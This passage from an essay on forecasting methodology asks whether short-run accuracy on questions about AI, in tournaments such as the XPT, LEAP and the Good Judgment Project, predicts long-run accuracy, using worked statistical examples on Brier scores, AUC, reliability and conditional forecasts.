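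The institute plans to add new dataset questions and questions that forecasters answer with a range of numbers. Even then, ForecastBench will be of little use for judging who forecasts AI best, because science and technology of every kind made up only 4% of its original question bank. AI may also be an unusually difficult subject. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which it did in September.

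### What a bank of AI questions would need

A bank of AI questions could copy much of ForecastBench's method. Software could generate questions from regularly updated figures on benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, computing power, electricity use, job advertisements and reported accidents. Organisers would draw equal numbers from each topic so that questions about benchmarks, which are the easiest to find, didn't dominate the set.

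The organisers would also need to choose thresholds that don't favour optimists or pessimists. If a benchmark score is 40% and has been rising by 20 points a year, a question about whether it will pass 45% within a year favours optimists, and one about 90% favours pessimists. Setting some thresholds below the trend and others equally far above it would make the set more balanced. Benchmark scores soon reach their maximum, so the organisers would have to keep adding new benchmarks by a fixed rule, such as taking every one that a named research group adds to its list.

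Templates can't cover everything important. For the rest, organisers could ask AI researchers, superforecasters and policymakers to propose equal numbers of questions, have an independent editor write the resolution criteria, and report scores separately for each source. If experts won on the questions that experts proposed and lost on the others, the overall result would depend on who proposed the questions.

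Every question should have fixed interim deadlines, and both groups should forecast in every round without seeing market prices. That would avoid the long chain of comparisons between 2024 and 2026. It would require many forecasts, but each person could answer only some of the questions. LEAP has 339 experts and 60 superforecasters. If each of them answered a random 20 of 200 questions, every question would get about 34 forecasts from experts and six from superforecasters.

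Prizes for first place would do harm because forecasters who want to finish in the top few places have a reason to distort their probabilities, as Sempere and Lawsen (2021) explain in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. When most questions depend on how fast AI advances, the best way to come first is to forecast as if one speed were certain. Someone who does this will probably score badly, but among hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to be someone who did it and happened to pick the right speed. Paying all forecasters according to their own scores, under a proper scoring rule, would avoid this.

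## Whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy

Even a well-chosen set of questions only shows who forecasts well over the time the questions take to resolve, which in contests on AI has usually been a few years at most. Governments also want to know what AI will be able to do in 2040 or 2100. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, so trusting whoever has been most accurate so far means assuming that short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy.

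### Three claims that need different evidence

People often defend one of these claims with evidence for another:

- Accuracy falls as the forecast horizon gets longer.
- The people who are most accurate over short horizons are also the most accurate over long ones.
- The people who are most accurate over short horizons have different views of the distant future from everyone else.

Suppose experts have an average Brier score of 0.15 on one-year questions and superforecasters have 0.10. On ten-year questions, the scores are 0.22 and 0.20. Both groups are less accurate on the ten-year questions, but the superforecasters are still ahead. (Their lead is smaller, so confirming it would take about six times as many questions.) If the ten-year scores were swapped, both groups would still be less accurate on the ten-year questions, but anyone who relied on the one-year ranking would have picked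 the wrong group.

The main studies can test different claims:

| Evidence | Does accuracy fall with distance? | Do the same people stay ahead? | Do accurate people hold different views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project | Only over months | Only over months | No |
| Geopolitical forecasts from 1988 and 1997 | Yes, up to 25 years | For groups | No |
| A million resolved questions | Yes, up to several years | No | No |
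| XPT | Not until 2030 | Not until 2030 | Yes |

### Skill that lasts from one season to the next

The best evidence that forecasting skill persists comes from the Good Judgment Project. Atanasov and Himmelstein explain that each season of the project lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions, and that the project picked the top 2% of forecasters at the end of each season. These forecasters stayed ahead the next season, though their elite teams helped them.

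Atanasov and Himmelstein also reviewed more than 40 measures that might identify good forecasters. Measures of past accuracy were generally the best guide, followed by agreement with other forecasters, behaviour on the forecasting site, results on psychological tests and, last, expertise.

This shows that people who are good at questions lasting a few months tend to stay good at them, but not that they would be good at questions lasting ten years. In the first season of a follow-up tournament that IARPA ran in 2018, the average question stayed open for only 68 days.

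Some of the habits behind the superforecasters' success may also help less over long horizons. According to AI Impacts, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that the project's best forecasters were more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics than the rest, and that they spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. The project rewarded people for their accuracy on every day that a question was open, so someone who reacted quickly to news gained a lot. But a government that needs a forecast for 2050 today can't wait for later updates. Analysts could measure how much updating matters by scoring only each person's first forecast on each question.

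How much of a lead survives depends on the correlation between short-run and long-run skill:

Expected long-run lead = short-run lead × correlation

If superforecasters are two standard deviations above average on short-run questions and the correlation between short-run and long-run accuracy is 0.5, they should be one standard deviation above average on long-run questions. If the correlation is 0.1, they should be only 0.2 standard deviations above average.

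### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Scoring old forecasts would be quicker than collecting new ones and waiting, but most old forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. It reached about 6.15 billion, so the forecast was about 3% too high. Without a stated range or probability, nobody can tell whether a 3% miss is better or worse than the forecasters expected.

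*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a rare exception. It uses probabilities that specialists and generalists gave in 1988 and 1997 for the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics because such changes are slow and rare, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate.

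One of their measures was the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to commentators, gives these figures for nuclear proliferation:

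| | Shortest horizon | 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Border changes were harder to forecast. Even at five years, the AUC was only 0.86, and the specialists had no advantage over the generalists. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, one of the commentaries, suggests that nuclear proliferation is technical enough for specialist knowledge to matter.

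These results are encouraging for specialists, who stayed ahead of generalists on proliferation for 25 years. The specialists put 2% of pairs in the wrong order at the shortest horizon and 3% at 25 years, while the generalists went from 7% to 11%. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that the specialists' edge grew with the forecast horizon, and the gap in AUC did widen from 0.05 to 0.08. But both groups' errors rose by about half, so the specialists' relative edge hardly changed.

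An AUC above 0.9 is also less impressive than it sounds when events are rare. Suppose five countries out of 100 acquire nuclear weapons. A forecaster who knows only that the five will come from a list of 15 plausible candidates, and gives all 15 the same probability, gets an AUC of 0.95. Most of that score comes from ruling out countries like Luxembourg. The AUC also ignores calibration, so a forecaster who gave every candidate 3% would get the same AUC as one who gave them all 90%.

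The study provides little evidence about how superforecasters would have done, because nobody had identified any by 1997 and the generalists weren't chosen for accuracy. It does show that experts can keep an advantage for decades on one subject and have none on another. Some questions about AI resemble the first subject and some the second. Building data centres takes years of visible work, as building a bomb does, but a government may decide to ban a type of AI system as suddenly as a region secedes.

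### A million questions, by horizon and field

The study that first circulated as *The knowability of the future* appeared in PNAS in October 2026. It covers questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, with horizons from hours to years. In *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) wrote "Can't beat that" about its main finding, that events happened about as often as the crowds expected.

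Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, argues that calibration alone is a poor standard. Half the teams playing in a sports league's matches win, so a market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless for predicting which team would win. Decker therefore compared the markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts. The markets consistently beat all of them except sports betting odds, so market prices contain useful information.

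According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They later became more accurate mainly because people got better at telling what would happen from what wouldn't. This suggests that forecasting further ahead weakens that ability more than it weakens calibration.

Suppose 30 of 100 events will happen. Early on, the crowd gives every event a 30% chance, for a Brier score of 0.21. Later it gives 50 of the events a 50% chance, and 25 of those happen. It gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and five of those happen. The score improves to 0.17, although the forecasts were perfectly calibrated both times.

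If every group is poor at distinguishing long-range events that will happen from those that won't, the groups will differ mainly in how much AI progress they expect overall. A 20-year comparison might then show little more than which group expected the right amount.

The PNAS study is limited evidence about long-run forecasts of AI. A quarter of the way through a one-year contract, the outcome is only nine months away. The data cover ten years, so they can't include 25-year forecasts, and they omit long questions that haven't resolved. The study also scores whole crowds, whose members come and go, so it can't show whether the same people stay ahead.

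Its results by field also need care when applied to AI. NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms overestimated the chances of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated those in elections. But according to Alexander, top forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so lowering every AI forecast because crowds overestimate technology would have made many of those forecasts worse.

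Analysts who compare horizons also need to allow for the fact that distant questions are often more uncertain. A plot in *data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, does this for Metaculus. It shows the crowd's actual Brier scores at different distances from resolution, and the analyst also calculated the score that a perfectly calibrated crowd would expect:

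Expected Brier score = average of *p* × (1 − *p*)

If both scores get worse at the same rate as events get more distant, forecasters know less about distant events but are aware of it. If the actual score gets worse faster, they are too confident about distant events. Running the same calculation separately for experts and superforecasters could show which group better understands the limits of its knowledge.

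### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100 in the XPT

The XPT's organisers hoped short-run accuracy would help settle the disagreement about long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, then compared their forecasts of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run views are most credible.

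This finding describes what accurate forecasters believe, but it can't show whether they are right, because nobody knows what will have happened by 2100. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 5%. The accurate forecasters all say between 4% and 6%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 1% and the other half say 9%. Both groups average 5%, so accuracy has no correlation with belief, yet the individual accurate forecasters are much closer to the best estimate. Analysts should therefore compare the spread of forecasts within each group as well as the medians.

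Even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that the accurate forecasters were right about 2100. Many of the resolved questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who expects little to change would do well on those questions and would probably also give a low risk of extinction, so that expectation alone could produce the correlation.

### How a strong correlation can look weak

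A correlation also shrinks when researchers measure either quantity badly. With only 38 resolved questions, a participant's accuracy score contains a lot of luck. Reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two similar sets of questions of the same length. Then

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and belief about some risk is 0.5. If accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.3 and the measure of belief is perfectly reliable, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √0.3, or about 0.27. If the measure of belief instead has a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation falls to about 0.23.

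The 0.3 is only an illustration, but analysts could estimate the real figure from the XPT's public data by splitting the resolved questions into two halves, keeping related questions together, and checking whether the same people did well on both. Adding questions would raise the reliability slowly. If 38 questions give a reliability of 0.3, reaching 0.7 would take about 200 equally informative ones.

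A narrow range of skill lowers the correlation further. A coach who studied only professional basketball players might find little connection between height and success, because nearly all of them are tall. The XPT's participants were all superforecasters or experts, and the public did far worse than they did. If *r* is the correlation in a wider population, and *u* is the spread of skill among participants divided by the spread in that population, then

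Correlation among participants = *u* × *r* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*² × *r*²)

If participants' skill varies half as much as the wider population's, a correlation of 0.5 drops to 0.28. The accuracy scores also become less reliable, because the luck in them stays the same while the differences in skill shrink. A reliability of 0.3 in the wider population becomes about 0.10 among participants. Together, these effects reduce the observed correlation to only about 0.09.

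The XPT was too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.09 from zero. Even if all 169 participants had answered every question, the margin of error would have been about plus or minus 0.15. The near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence that skill and beliefs about risk are unrelated. But they do show that the XPT's short-run results don't yet support either side's view of 2100.

### Would short-run skill carry over to AI?

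Short-run accuracy may predict long-run accuracy because some forecasting skills are useful on almost any subject. Someone who has learned that they are right only 70% of the time when they feel 90% sure can apply that lesson to AI. *Predicting progress* reports a three-year tournament in which 520 people forecast trends in global welfare, such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels. Intellectual humility (recognising the limits of one's knowledge) consistently predicted accuracy, especially in volatile areas, and was a much stronger predictor than fluid intelligence. The humbler forecasters updated more often and had better-calibrated ranges.

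Better ranges should help even with a single forecast about 2040, but frequent updating mainly helps people who can revise their forecasts, as LEAP's panel can in its repeated surveys.

One argument that short-run accuracy may not predict long-run accuracy is that AI may break the trends that good forecasters rely on. If AI starts to do most AI research, for example, past growth may be a poor guide to what follows. A forecaster who usually does well by assuming that little will change would then do badly when forecasts mattered most. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work elsewhere seem to fail on AI, though he says some experts don't think there is a problem. The underestimates of AI progress could also all come from one long period of fast progress.

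Long-run questions may also be a different kind of task from short-run ones. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* compares the XPT's long-range forecasts to opinion polls, because the forecasts depend on so many uncertain steps. If an outcome requires ten steps, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it, its overall chance is 35%. A forecaster who thinks each step has an 85% chance gets 20%, and one who thinks 95% gets 60%. A ten-point disagreement that would hardly matter on a single question thus becomes a 40-point disagreement about the outcome. The argument applies less to some forecasts, such as those of population, which don't depend on a long chain of surprises.

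The lack of feedback is harder to overcome. If an event has a 1% chance each time, there is a 37% chance that it won't happen at all in 100 tries. So a forecaster who says 1% and another who says 0.1% could both answer 100 questions without anyone learning which is better calibrated. The XPT's domain experts and superforecasters differed about eightfold on the risk of human extinction from AI, and neither group can have practised on anything similar.

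It therefore seems reasonable to give some weight to forecasters' short-run accuracy when judging their forecasts of slow, measurable trends, such as electricity use in 2035. There is much less reason to do so for forecasts of extinction, because forecasters get no feedback on them and the groups disagree about how the world works.

### Reciprocal scoring

One substitute for waiting for outcomes is reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-run questions. Karger and colleagues suggest "shadowing" every slow question this way, by asking people to forecast both the outcome and the other team's median. They note that scores for predicting other people's forecasts are highly correlated with scores for predicting real outcomes, at least in the short run. This makes sense because a group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts.

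Scoring people by how close they come to a group's forecast works badly when the group is wrong. Suppose the XPT had scored answers to its question about the mathematical olympiad against the superforecasters' median of 2.3%. Someone who said 30% would have received a penalty of 0.077, and someone who copied the median would have received none. But once AI reached gold-medal level, the person who said 30% would have had the better Brier score, 0.49 against 0.955.

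Keeping the teams apart makes collusion difficult, but it doesn't prevent laziness or conformity. Two teams could get perfect scores without thinking if both answered 50% to every question, and teams that have read the same articles may make the same mistake. Karger and colleagues recommend being wary of scores based on agreement between teams unless they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict real outcomes.

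Some researchers already ask people to predict their peers' answers when a question can't resolve soon. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts when computers would have subjective experience. They also asked the experts to predict other people's answers, and examined how the accuracy of those predictions related to the experts' own forecasts. They warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find such computers plausible. Someone can predict peers well in such a sample by knowing the views of a particular community.

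Organisers can test reciprocal scoring on AI questions that resolve within a year or two. They would calculate how well each person predicted the other team's medians on one set of questions, then check how accurate that person's own forecasts were on a different set. The results would support the method if people who predicted the medians well were also more accurate on the second set, including on questions where the median was badly wrong. If they did better only where the median was about right, the method would mostly be rewarding agreement. AI is a good subject for this test because so many medians have been wrong.

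### Early indicators and conditional forecasts

Organisers can also ask about early signs of a long-run outcome. In an example from Karger and colleagues, experts in 2015 nominated three early warning signs that AI would disrupt white-collar work by about 2040. Each sign was meant to be strongly related to the outcome but only weakly related to the other signs, so that it added new information.

Conditional forecasts connect a sign to the outcome. Suppose experts give a 60% chance that AI will pass some test of office work by 2028, and superforecasters give 20%. Both groups agree that major disruption by 2040 has a 50% chance if AI passes and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Then

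Experts' forecast for 2040 = 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

Superforecasters' forecast for 2040 = 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

If AI passes the test, both groups should move to 50%, which is closer to the experts' original forecast. If AI fails, both should move to 10%, which is closer to the superforecasters'. We can make this comparison before 2040, but it depends on the conditional forecasts, which nobody can check until then.

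The most useful indicators are therefore ones where the groups disagree about how likely the early sign is but agree about what it would imply for the long-run outcome. If superforecasters thought disruption had a 10% chance whether or not AI passed the test, the result would give them no reason to change that forecast. The indicator would then show who was better at forecasting the test but provide no evidence about 2040.

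Conditional forecasts also don't show what causes what. In Alexander's example, a bad economy helps the Democrats win an election and continues afterwards. A correct forecast that the economy will be bad if they win doesn't mean that they will harm it. An indicator can be a useful warning without being a cause. But if a government acts on it, say by banning AI systems that pass the test, the indicator may no longer predict the outcome.

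Researchers can study such forecasts more quickly with computer games. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on from there many times. They can then see how often each outcome occurs and what difference the change made. The same method could test whether people who forecast best ten turns ahead also forecast best 200 turns ahead, although the real world can surprise people in more ways than a game with fixed rules.

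To judge real indicators, organisers should record the conditional forecasts before any of the indicators resolve. The indicators would gain support if both groups then updated as they had said they would, and if later outcomes occurred about as often as the conditional forecasts implied. If a group kept its old long-run forecast and explained afterwards why an indicator hadn't mattered, that would count against the indicators.

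### Overlapping horizons in LEAP and the XPT

A third approach is to extend the horizon in steps. Analysts can check whether people who are accurate one year ahead are also accurate two years ahead, then compare two years with four, and so on. Suppose skill at one horizon has a correlation of 0.8 with skill at twice that horizon. If nothing else connects the horizons, the correlation between one year and 16 years, which is four doublings, is 0.8 to the fourth power, or 0.41. It would be higher if part of the skill were useful at every horizon, and lower if the skill needed changed suddenly at some horizon, such as the point beyond which forecasts can't follow a trend.

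LEAP is well suited to testing this because it surveys the same panel repeatedly and often asks about several dates, such as 2027, 2030 and 2040. If it keeps asking about the same 2030 outcomes, analysts could score forecasts made five, three and one years ahead. The questions would be identical, so a change in the gap between groups couldn't come from a change in question difficulty. If one group stayed ahead at all three distances, that would strengthen the case for trusting short-run records. If superforecasters led at one year and experts led at five, a decision maker who relied on one-year results would choose the wrong group for longer forecasts.

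The XPT will allow a test over a longer period when its next questions resolve in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. Others are about computer research spending, the share of people in the labour force, global temperatures and deadly public health emergencies. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to study how short-run accuracy relates to accuracy over five to eight years, and whether people who do well over that longer period have different views of existential risk.

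If participants who did well on the 38 early questions also did well in 2030, on climate and health as well as AI, that would be evidence that short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy. If they did well again only on AI, they might just have expected fast progress both times. A correlation near zero would be evidence against a link, but only if the scores were reliable enough to reveal one. If both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.15. Even with all 169 participants, the XPT would have only about a 50% chance of detecting it, and the experts' high dropout rate lowers that chance. An 80% chance would require about 350 participants, so analysts will probably need to combine the XPT with LEAP and other panels.
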